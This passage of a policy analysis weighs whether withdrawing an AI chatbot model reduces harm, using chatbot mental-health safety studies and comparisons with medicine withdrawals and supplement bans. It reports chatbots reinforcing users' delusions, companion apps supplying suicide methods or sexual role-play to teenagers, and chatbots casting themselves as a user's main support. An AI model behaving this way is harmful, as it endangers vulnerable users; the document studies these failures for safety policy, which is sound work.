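Empathy hardly differed between the old model and the newer ones. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger but worse at withholding advice that should come from a professional. These changes nearly cancel out in the weighted total, where the differences are not statistically significant, so a provider that looked only at the total would miss them.

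The averages also don't show how low scores fell within a conversation. With a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But in the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher on advice safety, at 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

Ratios between these scores depend on whether one compares the scores themselves or their shortfalls from a perfect 10. GPT-5-mini's crisis detection score is only 9% higher than GPT-4o's, but its shortfall is half as large (0.80 against 1.59). On advice safety, GPT-5-mini's shortfall is 2.4 times as large as GPT-4o's. The scale gives no basis for deciding which comparison better reflects the number of people harmed.

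The study has other weaknesses. Nobody checked the automated scores against clinicians' ratings, and one of the two researchers founded the company that sells the scoring tool. GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, so subscribers who lost GPT-4o may have moved to a better model.

Some rivals would also be safer than GPT-4o. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested how five chatbots responded to simulated psychosis. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini often reinforced delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). GPT-4o users recommended Claude to each other more than any other rival, so some of those who left OpenAI probably reduced their risk.

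### What chatbots do after a user refuses help

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, give a reason not to assume that a newer model is safer. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each began with a statement about suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. The simulated user declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

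Every chatbot recommended help at the start, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply, so they would all have seemed about equally safe in a test of first replies alone. They differed in what they did after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. Once the subject had changed, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned to the recommendation in 1.3% of conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 99.3%.

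A chatbot can be persistent without giving good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked whether the user was safe in only 2.0% of its replies to refusals, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of its replies. Claude Opus 5.5 also brought up outside help again in 76.0% of conversations after the change of subject. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. When chatbots urged the user to get help, they asked what was stopping the user in only 2.0% of replies.

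The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version gave up sooner. Persistence roughly halved in both OpenAI pairs but fell only slightly in the two Claude pairs, where it was already near zero. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is a concern if a provider is withdrawing a model because people depend on it too much.

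### The same model in a different product

Most of these tests used the API, so they measured the model without the app that surrounds it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the ChatGPT app with the API directly. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 each, they ran 14 conversations of 20 turns in ChatGPT, pasting in each message by hand, and another 14 through the API. Another AI played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded the replies.

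GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to help about one-fortieth as often. OpenAI presents the two versions as equivalent, so the difference probably came from instructions or filters that ChatGPT adds. A wrapper service that adds no instructions or filters of its own would give its customers something like the API version. The model would be the same, but the ratio for negative behaviour would be close to 2, slightly above the break-even ratio of 1.87 in the invented example.

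This study is small, and its graders agreed only moderately. For GPT-5, the API version behaved somewhat better than the app. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The GPT-4o wrappers now on sale use an older snapshot of the model, so they need separate testing.

Several other parts of a product affect its harm rate:

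- Age checks. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, found some form of age verification on 9 of 25 popular chatbots, counting those that simply ask for a date of birth.
- Moderation. All ten general assistants in that study had a policy on self-harm content, but only 7 of the 15 companion chatbots did. A policy may also fail in one part of a product. In a review from when Character.AI still admitted teenagers, Common Sense Media's *Character.AI* reported that switching to voice mode removed the teen safeguards for some testers.
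- Memory. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation can notice that someone is getting worse, but it can also keep building on a delusion. DelusionEval did not test memory features.
- Engagement features. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five popular companion apps, describes them as businesses that use simulated relationships to retain users and make money from them. Such features may raise harm simply by increasing use.
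- Incident reporting. A provider can fix only the failures it hears about. For a test by the non-profit Transluce, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats for patterns and shared them in anonymised form, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A two-person wrapper company is unlikely to have anyone doing this.
- Legal accountability. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026, and families have sued OpenAI and Google. An anonymous operator abroad has less to fear from either.

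A wrapper also splits these responsibilities between two companies. The company that runs the model may not know that a customer is 15, and the app's seller cannot retrain the model.

### Companion apps and open-weight models

Tests of finished products suggest that companion apps are considerably more dangerous than general assistants in a crisis. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, a researcher posed as teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, had been sexually assaulted or had a drug problem. Two paediatricians graded the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83.3% of the general assistants' responses appropriate but only 22.2% of the companions', so the companions failed 4.7 times as often. The companions were also 6 times as likely to miss the teenager's need for further care and 3.3 times as likely not to name a source of help.

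A larger test reached a similar result. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through public apps, with an AI playing six suicidal people of different ages. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. An automated judge counted "red flags", such as glorifying suicide or supplying a method. Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, and general assistants averaged 5.0.

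The assistants differ widely, which the ratio of 3 does not show. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 red flags, as many as the mildest companion in the test, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. A Grok user who moved to a companion app would therefore encounter about 1.3 times as many red flags, and a GPT-5.5 user about 7 times as many. The ratio also depends on the measure. GPT-5.5 had at least one red flag in 48.3% of conversations, so even an app with red flags in every conversation would be only 2.1 times as bad on that measure.

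Common Sense Media's ratings support the same conclusion, but they can't be used to calculate a ratio. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) found that testers could easily get past age gates and draw companions into sexual role-play or dangerous advice. Common Sense Media thought a standard assistant might be less risky for a teenager who wanted someone to listen. However, its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated general assistants "Unacceptable", the lowest of five grades, for teenagers' mental health support, although they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide. Each grade combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

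There is less evidence on open-weight models. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety test, found unsafe response rates ranging from 11.06% for one Qwen model to 28.43% for Kimi-K2.5, so no single harm rate describes open-weight models as a group. That test used the models as released. Nobody seems to have published a comparable mental health test of versions whose safeguards users have removed, which an uncensored imitator would probably run. A provider that expects users to move to such a service will have to test it.

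### Why a test score is not a harm rate

A safety test counts bad replies, not the people harmed by them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gets closer to a harm rate by estimating exposure. It multiplies the number of young people who ask AI for mental health advice by how often they do so each month, the platform's share of use, and the share of conversations on a given topic. Multiplying the result by the test's failure rate gives an estimate of the number of inadequate replies. For ChatGPT conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimate is roughly 100,000 interactions in which the reply showed too little empathy or understanding, but it is unknown how many of those led to an injury.

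A ratio requires less information than two separate rates, because anything that stays the same when a person moves cancels out. What remains is:

harm ratio = ratio of use × ratio of failure rates × ratio of harm per failure.

Safety tests estimate how often a model fails, but not how much people use it or how much damage each failure does. If a companion app fails 3 times as often as the old model and people use it twice as much, it does 6 times as much harm, assuming that each failure does equal damage. But bad advice may do more damage when it comes from a companion the user loves.

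The terms should describe the same people on both services. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users talk to it about suicide. A companion app for lonely people might well have a higher share of such users, and more emergencies, even if its replies were just as good. Dividing one service's emergencies by the other's would then make the app look less safe because its users were more vulnerable. Sending the same simulated users to every service avoids this problem.

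The simulated users in the refusal study declined help in the same words whatever the chatbot said, whereas a real person might soften or explain. Replayed conversations are more realistic, but they can still mislead. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots, which were mostly GPT-4o. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the researchers had picked conversations in which the original replies were harmful. The replay also left out ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, so it may understate the risk in real use.

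Short tests tend to miss problems that build up. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), the average failure rate of ten models rose from 9.80% after one turn to 28.14% after seven. In DelusionEval, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model had 350 earlier messages in context. But 404 Media reported that the safer chatbots in the New York and London study became more cautious as conversations went on. A ratio from short conversations could therefore be too low for people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

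### Using a low, middle and high ratio

With this much uncertainty, a provider should run the calculation with three ratios instead of one. The comparisons by Liao and colleagues suggest ratios of 1.3, 3 and 7 for a move from a general assistant to a companion app, if harm is proportional to red flags. The table applies these ratios to existing users in the second invented example, varies the share of attached users who choose the imitator, and keeps everything else the same. A minus sign means fewer harmful events per year than if the old model had stayed.

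| Imitator's harm rate, relative to the old model | 10% of attached users move | 30% move | 60% move | Break-even share of attached users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | −518 | −374 | −158 | 82% |
| 3 | −374 | +42 | +666 | 28% |
| 7 | −35 | +1,021 | +2,605 | 11% |

If only 10% of attached users move, the withdrawal reduces harm at all three ratios, so the provider can withdraw the model without knowing which ratio is right. At 60%, the decision depends on the ratio. The lowest ratio is probably the most realistic for a dangerous model, since such a model resembles Grok 4.3 in this test more than GPT-5.5. Users of a safer model would lose more by moving to a companion app.

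The provider should not base its decision on the most likely ratio alone, because the withdrawal would do much more harm if the high ratio were correct. Suppose the provider gives the three ratios probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and expects 60% of attached users to move. The withdrawal then has a 70% chance of reducing harm, but it adds an average of about 283 events a year.

In a case like that, the provider should try to narrow the range before it acts. It can run the same test on the old model, the successor and the services that attached users say they would try, through the apps that customers use. Liao and colleagues have released their data and code, and Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026. If the old model is causing serious harm, the provider can restrict it for the users at greatest risk while the tests run, although some of them may leave as a result.

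## What withdrawn and restricted medicines show

There is no count of harm before and after the AI withdrawals of 2023 to 2026. Medicines are easier to study because researchers can link the exact date of a withdrawal or restriction to prescription records and death certificates. Some withdrawals and restrictions saved lives, while others moved people to drugs that were just as dangerous or worse.

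### Co-proxamol in Britain

Co-proxamol was a prescription painkiller that combined paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) with an opioid, dextropropoxyphene. A lethal dose was not much larger than a normal one, and between 1997 and 1999 people in England and Wales used it for suicide more often than any other single drug. In January 2005 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that co-proxamol would be withdrawn by the end of 2007. It advised doctors to start no new patients on the drug and to move existing patients to alternatives, beginning with paracetamol and ibuprofen. Patients who found the change difficult could stay on co-proxamol until the withdrawal.

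Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning*, studied those three years with an interrupted time series, using the trends of 1998 to 2004 as the baseline. Prescriptions fell by about 59%. The paper also estimated 295 fewer suicides, but the Office for National Statistics later revised its data because of problems coding painkiller deaths. Hawton's *Erratum* (2011) corrects the estimate to 226 fewer suicides (95% interval 190 to 262), a fall of 48%. The paper's abstract still gives the old number, which is about 30% too high.

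*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis to 2010. The table gives its estimates for an average quarter. The six alternatives are paracetamol, codeine, co-codamol, co-dydramol, dihydrocodeine and tramadol. The suicides include deaths for which the coroner could not establish intent.

| Per quarter, 2005–2010 | Expected without the withdrawal | Estimated with it | Change (95% interval) |
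|---|---|---|---|
| Co-proxamol prescriptions | 1,018,000 | 482,000 | −536,000 (−941,000 to −130,000) |
| Prescriptions of the six alternatives | 9,436,000 | 10,889,000 | +1,453,000 (+1,200,000 to +1,706,000) |
| Suicides with co-proxamol | 34 | 13 | −21 (−34 to −8) |
| Suicides with the six alternatives | 38 | 40 | +2 (−10 to +13) |

Over six years, this comes to about 500 fewer suicides with co-proxamol, or 600 fewer deaths when accidental poisonings are included. Deaths from the alternatives did not rise significantly, but some people may have switched to them. The top of the interval is 13 extra suicides a quarter with the alternatives, which would cancel more than half of the 21 prevented. On the central estimates, the withdrawal prevented about 19 suicides a quarter after allowing for substitution.

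Substitution probably did so little damage because the alternatives were much safer. Based on the figures in the table, there would have been about 33 suicides per million co-proxamol prescriptions without the withdrawal, compared with 4 per million for the alternatives, so co-proxamol was about eight times as dangerous per prescription. The true gap is probably wider, because the 4 per million includes deaths from paracetamol and co-codamol bought without a prescription. Deaths would therefore fall even if every patient switched to an alternative.

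Prescriptions of the alternatives rose by nearly three times as much as co-proxamol prescriptions fell. This isn't a diversion ratio, because doctors were also cutting back on anti-inflammatory painkillers after a separate safety scare.

The studies did not measure whether people turned to methods of suicide other than poisoning. The estimated change in all suicides was +11 a quarter, with an interval from −81 to +104, which is too wide to detect a fall of 21. A recession also began in 2008. Hawton and colleagues thought a large shift to other methods unlikely, because people often seem to prefer a particular one. Two of the researchers had given evidence to the committee that evaluated the drug, although the deaths they counted came from national records.

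Ireland took the same drug off the market all at once, in January 2006. Over the next three years, hospitals saw 84% fewer intentional overdoses involving it than in the three years before, according to *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital*. Sales of other prescription compound painkillers rose by 48% in the first year, but overdoses with other painkillers rose by much less than overdoses with the withdrawn drug fell. A three-year timetable was therefore not essential, at least where doctors could prescribe something else.

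### Codeine in Australia

In February 2018 Australia stopped pharmacies from selling low-strength codeine, an opioid painkiller, without a prescription. The government had announced the change 14 months earlier. Calls about intentional codeine overdoses to the New South Wales Poisons Information Centre, which handles about half of Australia's poisoning calls, dropped by 51% (95% interval 23% to 79%) and showed no sign of rising again over the following year. This estimate leaves out the period between the announcement and the change, when patients and doctors may already have been adjusting.

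There was little sign of a shift to stronger drugs. Sales of low-strength codeine fell by 87%, while sales of high-strength codeine, which had always required a prescription, changed by −4% (interval −20% to +15%). Overdose calls about other opioids also changed by −4% (interval −33% to +24%).

Sewage testing can measure drug consumption without relying on sales data or honest reporting. *A wastewater-based evaluation* found that Australians' total codeine consumption fell by about 37%.

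The evaluation, published in 2022, also found a smaller fall in regional areas (32%) than in cities (38%). People in regional areas had been using about 40% more codeine each than people in cities.

Some former buyers went to a doctor. Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids*, examined records from 464 general practice clinics in Victoria. In the month after the rescheduling, doctors prescribed codeine to an additional 76 people per 10,000 (interval 49 to 103). Others bought different over-the-counter painkillers. According to UNSW's *Over-the-counter painkiller sales up after codeine rescheduling*, these carry less risk of dependence but can damage the liver, stomach or kidneys if people take too much.

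The rise in sales does not seem to have come from the heaviest codeine users. *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* found that people who had regularly used codeine were taking less paracetamol and ibuprofen 12 months after the change than before it. One likely reason is that many low-strength codeine pills also contained one of those drugs. Sales figures alone would have been misleading about the behavior of the people at greatest risk.

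### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid oxycodone that releases its dose over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, which made it popular for misuse and especially dangerous. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original in the US and replaced it with a version that was hard to crush.

Purdue changed its product rather than withdrawing it. Pain patients could take the new pill as before, at the same price, and people could still misuse it by swallowing too many. The nearest AI equivalent is blocking one function, as X did with Grok's image edits, rather than shutting down a model. Purdue made the switch without public notice, so people who misused the drug had little time to prepare.

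Heroin deaths in the US rose steeply soon afterwards. The timing alone does not prove that the new pill was responsible, because states and the federal government were introducing other opioid policies at the same time. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, separated the effects by comparing states. In a national survey from before the change, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in states like Rhode Island, where more people had misused OxyContin. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all states equally. This is a difference-in-differences design that compares states by degree of exposure, rather than comparing an affected group with an unaffected one.

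The design assumes that heroin deaths in high-misuse and low-misuse states would otherwise have followed the same trend. They did before 2010, when a state's OxyContin misuse had almost no relationship with its heroin death rate (a correlation of 0.019). The states diverged from 2011, and by 2013 each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Most other versions of the model gave estimates between 1.3 and 3.8. Few states differ by a whole percentage point, so one standard deviation of misuse is a more realistic comparison. In the simplest model, that difference was associated with about 0.5 more deaths per 100,000, against a baseline of about 1.1.

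Alpert and colleagues also tested other explanations. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, though it should have if broader opioid policies were the cause. Leaving out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, made little difference. Heroin prices had not fallen further in states with high OxyContin misuse than in other states. They attribute up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013 to the new pill, but that figure depends on extrapolating to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists.

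In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point for heroin deaths. September 2010, the month after the reformulation, fitted best. They also divided the states by how much oxycodone they had received and by their earlier heroin death rate, a rough sign of how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths rose most in states where both were high, and combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not slow down there. Growth in combined deaths did slow in states where oxycodone use was high but heroin was scarcer. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

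Neither team found a fall in total deaths nationwide. Evans and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that one heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death. Their result is also consistent with a modest net fall or rise, so it doesn't fully support their claim that replacement was one-for-one. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for all overdoses were too imprecise to show whether total deaths changed.

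### How a minority of users cancelled the benefit

Most people who misused OxyContin did not switch to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in addiction treatment, of whom 33% had replaced it with other drugs. About 70% of that group chose heroin, or 23% of everyone surveyed. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs. The share who switched to heroin is probably lower among OxyContin users in general, because people in treatment are likely to be more dependent than most.

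Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at about 0.15% for people who use pain medicines recreationally and 0.5% for people who use heroin. On these figures, heroin is about 3.3 times as dangerous, so the simple break-even share would be 30%. But the simple formula assumes that everyone who does not move stops, and hardly anyone stopped here. If 3% stop and the rest carry on at the old risk, the break-even share is only about 1%. A provider relying on the simple formula might therefore wrongly conclude that a 23% move was safe.

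That figure is too pessimistic, because the new pill probably reduced the risk for at least some of the people who kept taking it. Still, it shows how much depends on what the remaining users do. In the invented chatbot example, the share of users who stopped mattered little because those who did not choose the imitator had a much safer successor.

### Effects after the first few years

One could reasonably argue that the new pill would do more good over time, because although existing users might switch to heroin, fewer new people would become dependent. The argument about future users of a withdrawn AI model is the same. Evans and colleagues roughly estimated that the new pill might save only 120 lives a year in the long run.

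Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the same comparison between states to 2017 and found that the gap had widened. A state with one standard deviation more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation had about 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 than it would otherwise have had. Most of the increase came from deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl. They argue that the switch gave illicit suppliers more customers, and that those suppliers later began mixing in fentanyl, which is cheap and extremely potent. Fentanyl also spread into cocaine.

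The hoped-for fall in new dependence did not appear either. First-time treatment admissions for heroin rose more in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Treatment records are imperfect because some people never seek help and states report admissions differently, but a large fall in new cases should have been visible.

The long-run estimate is less certain than the one for 2013. Other causes had more time to affect deaths over seven years, and fentanyl may have spread faster in some states for unrelated reasons, such as the type of heroin sold there. Powell and Pacula adjusted for general painkiller misuse and several population characteristics, but they could not rule out every such difference. If they are right, heroin became more dangerous after people switched to it, so a calculation based on its dangers in 2010 would have greatly underestimated the eventual harm.

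### Benzodiazepines in New York and hydrocodone nationwide

In 1989, New York instead required doctors to prescribe benzodiazepines, sedatives used for anxiety and insomnia, on special forms that let the state monitor prescriptions. Prescriptions fell by 44% across the state and by 55% among people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those on low incomes, according to Patient Care Online's *Cutting benzodiazepines doesn't lower hip fracture risk*. Use did not change in neighbouring New Jersey, which kept its existing rules.

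Under the rule, benzodiazepine use fell by 95% among some 3,400 patients suspected of passing the drugs on, who were among its targets. But *An Empirical Review of the Impact of Triplicate Prescription of Benzodiazepines* describes other studies which found that patients who needed the drugs also lost them, often abruptly.

Reducing prescriptions did not clearly reduce harm. Benzodiazepines can make older people unsteady, but the comparison with New Jersey found no reduction in broken hips from prescribing fewer of them. Among a group of New York nursing home residents, the use of alternative drugs rose substantially, and researchers could not show any reduction in adverse events. Their paper, *Changes in prescribing patterns in long-term care facilities*, called such rules "tantamount to forced enrollment in a clinical trial" for the patients affected.

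In 2014 the US put hydrocodone combination painkillers under the stricter controls that already applied to oxycodone and morphine. The evidence on the effects is mixed. A systematic review cited in the Australian study of regular codeine users found some reductions in hydrocodone use, but also more prescribing of other opioids.

By then, patients who lost a prescription could also buy drugs from illicit online marketplaces, which had been operating since Silk Road launched in 2011. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* reports that the share of Global Drug Survey respondents who got at least some of their drugs from such sites rose from 4.7% in 2014 to 15% in 2020. These figures show that an alternative supply existed and was growing, but they cover all kinds of drugs and a self-selected group of users, so they cannot show how many people the hydrocodone rule sent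 there.

### Why the results differed

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that might explain the results. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Medicine | Dependence among those at risk | Main legal replacement | Help from a prescriber | Illicit supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-proxamol | Not the main problem | Much safer painkillers | Yes, with official advice | Small | Deaths fell |
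| Codeine in Australia | Some regular users | Milder painkillers | Available on request | Unclear | Overdose calls fell |
| OxyContin | Strong | The new pill, or other opioids | Little for people misusing it | Heroin, in many states | No clear fall in deaths, then a probable rise |
| Benzodiazepines in New York | Some patients | Other sedatives | Yes, but under surveillance | Street sales | Less use, no clear fall in harm |
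| Hydrocodone | Some patients | Other opioids | Yes | Street and online sales | Mixed |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, especially when the conditions tend to occur together. The best evidence on any single condition is the comparison within the OxyContin case, where the same product change had different results depending on how available heroin already was.

The evidence on prescribers is less direct, but comparing Britain with New York helps. A good prescriber knows who is taking the drug and can suggest a specific replacement, reduce the dose gradually, and make an exception for someone who is struggling. British doctors had three years to switch patients and a list of recommended alternatives. In New York, the forms also exposed doctors to investigation, which gave them a reason to stop prescribing benzodiazepines whether or not the alternative was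 better for the patient.

A prescriber can also help only their own patients. Many people who misused OxyContin had never had a prescription for it, so no doctor could guide them to something safer.

### What carries over to AI

The co-proxamol case suggests that a large movement of users need not be a problem. Almost everyone who took it for pain presumably switched to another painkiller, and deaths still fell because the alternatives were much less toxic. An AI provider with a clearly safer successor model is in a similar position with its casual users.

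OxyContin is a better guide to the risk from attached users. A minority of its users switched to something more dangerous, and this was enough to cancel the gains. The comparison between states also suggests that providers should check how easily users can find an imitator both before and after withdrawing a model. If uncensored companion apps are already popular among a model's users, the provider should assume that more of them will switch.

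The later spread of fentanyl is a reason to test an imitator more than once. In the first invented example, 10% of users went to an imitator with a harm rate of 25 per 1,000. That rate could rise to 72 before the withdrawal increased total harm. This wide margin would be much smaller if more users moved or the successor were less safe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI users have no prescriber to choose their next model. A provider can partly fill that role for people who don't mind which model they use by making the successor the default. But it cannot examine each user, and anyone who dislikes the successor can switch providers without permission. The provider also profits if users choose the successor, so its recommendation is less independent than a doctor's should be. Banned food supplements are closer to AI in that customers buy them without a prescription.

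Another difference is that anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost and send it to another country in minutes. Drug suppliers have to make and transport every dose, which is partly why heroin remained scarce in some states. Geography therefore probably protects AI users much less than it protected people in those states.

The evidence of dependence is also much weaker for AI. Doctors can diagnose opioid dependence, and stopping the drug causes physical withdrawal symptoms. The evidence on attached AI users comes mostly from posts, interviews and small surveys. In a group in addiction treatment, 23% moved to something more dangerous, but that doesn't justify assuming the same share of attached AI users would.

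Finally, a death certificate can list the drugs involved, but no comparable record shows which chatbot a person was using. Even a withdrawal that prevented as large a share of deaths as the co-proxamol withdrawal did might not be detectable in national statistics. Researchers would need to know who had used the withdrawn model and follow what happened to them to detect such an effect.

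## What supplement bans show

In the United States, a company can sell dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, without first getting an agency's approval. The same is true of AI apps, but not of prescription medicines. A supplement maker has to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling an ingredient introduced since 1994 and explain why it should be safe. But it does not have to test the ingredient, as Geller, Shehab and colleagues (2015) explain in *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements*.

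The FDA therefore acts mostly after a product is on sale. It must first establish that the supplement is adulterated (for example, because it is unsafe) or misbranded (FDA, 2015). A maker whose ingredient is banned can switch to an untested one and keep selling while the FDA builds a new case.

### Ephedra and the fall in poisonings

Ephedra, also called ma huang, is a herb that contains the stimulant ephedrine. Around 2000 it was the main ingredient in many American weight-loss and energy products. It produced modest short-term weight loss, but doctors linked it to heart attacks, strokes and seizures. UCSF's *Restriction or ban of Ephedra supported* (2003) reported that ephedra products made up less than 1% of US herbal supplement sales in 2001 but 62% of herbal reports to poison control centres. Relative to sales, ephedra products therefore generated more than 160 times as many reports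 as other herbal products. Publicity may have made people more likely to report ephedra, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The FDA proposed limiting the dose of ephedra in supplements in 1997, according to *Analytical Challenges and Metrological Approaches to Ensuring Dietary Supplement Quality*, and banned ephedra supplements in April 2004. The industry got the ban overturned in 2005, but a federal appeals court upheld it the following year.

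Zell-Kanter and colleagues (2015) counted ephedra cases in the national poison centre database, and Emery described the results in *FDA ban nearly wiped out deaths, poisonings from ephedra*. Reported poisonings fell 98%, from 10,326 in 2002 to 180 in 2013. Major effects, which usually meant critical care in hospital, fell from 108 in 2002 to three or fewer a year by 2008. Deaths peaked at seven in 2004, and the only later deaths were one in 2005 and one in 2007.

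Reports began falling about two years before the ban, so it did not cause the whole decline. Jerrold Leikin, one of the researchers, thought the early drop might have been natural fluctuation. Individuals and state attorneys general were also already suing manufacturers, which may have contributed. Neither explanation accounts for why reports stayed so low for a decade, so the ban probably caused most of the decline. It did not remove every product. *Safety and effectiveness of diet and detox teas for weight loss* describes a 2021 survey of supplement websites in which some products still listed ephedra.

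The poison centre figures cover only ephedra, so they would not include someone who switched to another stimulant and had a heart attack. By contrast, British research on co-proxamol also counted deaths from the painkillers that replaced it.

### The stimulants that followed

Scientific American's *Some Supplements Still Contain Untested Stimulant* reports that DMAA, one replacement for ephedra, was discovered in supplements in 2006, two years after the ephedra ban. DMAA had been a nasal decongestant until 1983, when the FDA withdrew its approval at the manufacturer's request. The FDA began sending warning letters about it in 2012, after doctors linked several deaths to supplements containing it.

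These letters were weaker than the ephedra ban. The FDA made a formal rule against ephedra but not against DMAA or its close chemical relative DMBA (Natural Products Insider, 2017). Several years after the letters began, the US Department of Defense still found more than 45 supplements with DMAA on the label.

Pieter Cohen, a physician at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts, has tracked many of these substances. In October 2014, one of his teams reported finding DMBA in 12 of 14 supplements that listed it or a related name on the label, according to PharmaLive's *FDA Warns 14 Sports Supplement Companies Of Illegal DMBA (AMP Citrate)*. The researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had extracted it from a plant. The FDA sent its warning letters in 2015.

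A third stimulant, BMPEA, is nearly identical in structure to amphetamine. It turned up in products whose labels listed the plant *Acacia rigidula*. Cohen, Bloszies and colleagues tested these products more than a year after FDA scientists reported the problem (*An amphetamine isomer whose efficacy and safety in humans has never been studied*, 2015). They found BMPEA in 11 of 21 brands, or 52.4%, compared with 42.9% in the FDA's earlier sample, as Medical News Today reported. The difference is two brands out of 21, so it does not show that BMPEA was spreading.

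Some direct evidence suggests that enforcement against one stimulant increased sales of another. BuzzFeed found a press release in which the supplier Hi-Tech said its *Acacia rigidula* extract was selling much better because of the FDA's "harsh stance" on DMAA. Cohen found BMPEA in three of the brands listed as customers in the release. But the release is advertising, and the part BuzzFeed quoted has no sales figures.

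### What remained on sale after the FDA acted

Cohen, Maller and colleagues (2014), in *Presence of Banned Drugs in Dietary Supplements Following FDA Recalls*, started with 274 supplements recalled between 2009 and 2012 because they contained hidden drugs. In summer 2013 they looked for the same products on the websites of manufacturers and retailers, leaving out general marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay. They included a product only if its name, manufacturer and distributor all matched the recall notice.

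Researchers found 27 recalled supplements still on sale and bought them an average of 34 months after the recall. The laboratory that tested them knew what each product claimed to do but not its name. Eighteen still contained a banned drug, and in 17 it was the same one the FDA had found. Six contained an additional banned drug. For example, three slimming products recalled for the appetite suppressant sibutramine now also contained phenolphthalein, a laxative.

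Some of these may have been old stock, since two of the 18 were past their expiry date when the researchers bought them. But one slimming product recalled in July 2011 had an expiry date of April 2018, so its maker very likely produced it after the recall.

A later study looked for stimulants that the FDA had named in public notices from 2013 to 2016. Of 21 brands that Cohen's team had bought in 2014, 12 were still on sale in 2017, according to Healio (2018). All 12 had contained at least one of four prohibited stimulants in 2014, and nine still did in 2017. Mezher (2018), in *Study Finds Stimulants in Supplements After FDA Action*, reported that three of the four, DMAA, BMPEA and oxilofrine, had become less common. The fourth, DMBA, appeared only in the 2017 samples. The FDA had already prohibited DMBA by then, so at least some makers were not looking for a legal replacement.

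The researchers tested only one sample of each product. The 2014 purchases were also not a true baseline for DMAA, because the FDA had publicly warned about that drug in 2013.

In 2022 Cohen's team published a similar check of 31 products that had received warning letters. WholeFoods Magazine reported that only one had been recalled and that nine were still on sale about six years later.

| FDA action | Products at the start | Found on sale later | Still with a prohibited drug | With a new or different one |
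|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls, 2009–2012 | 274 | 27 | 18 | 6 |
| Public notices, 2013–2016 | 21 | 12 | 9 | At least 1 |
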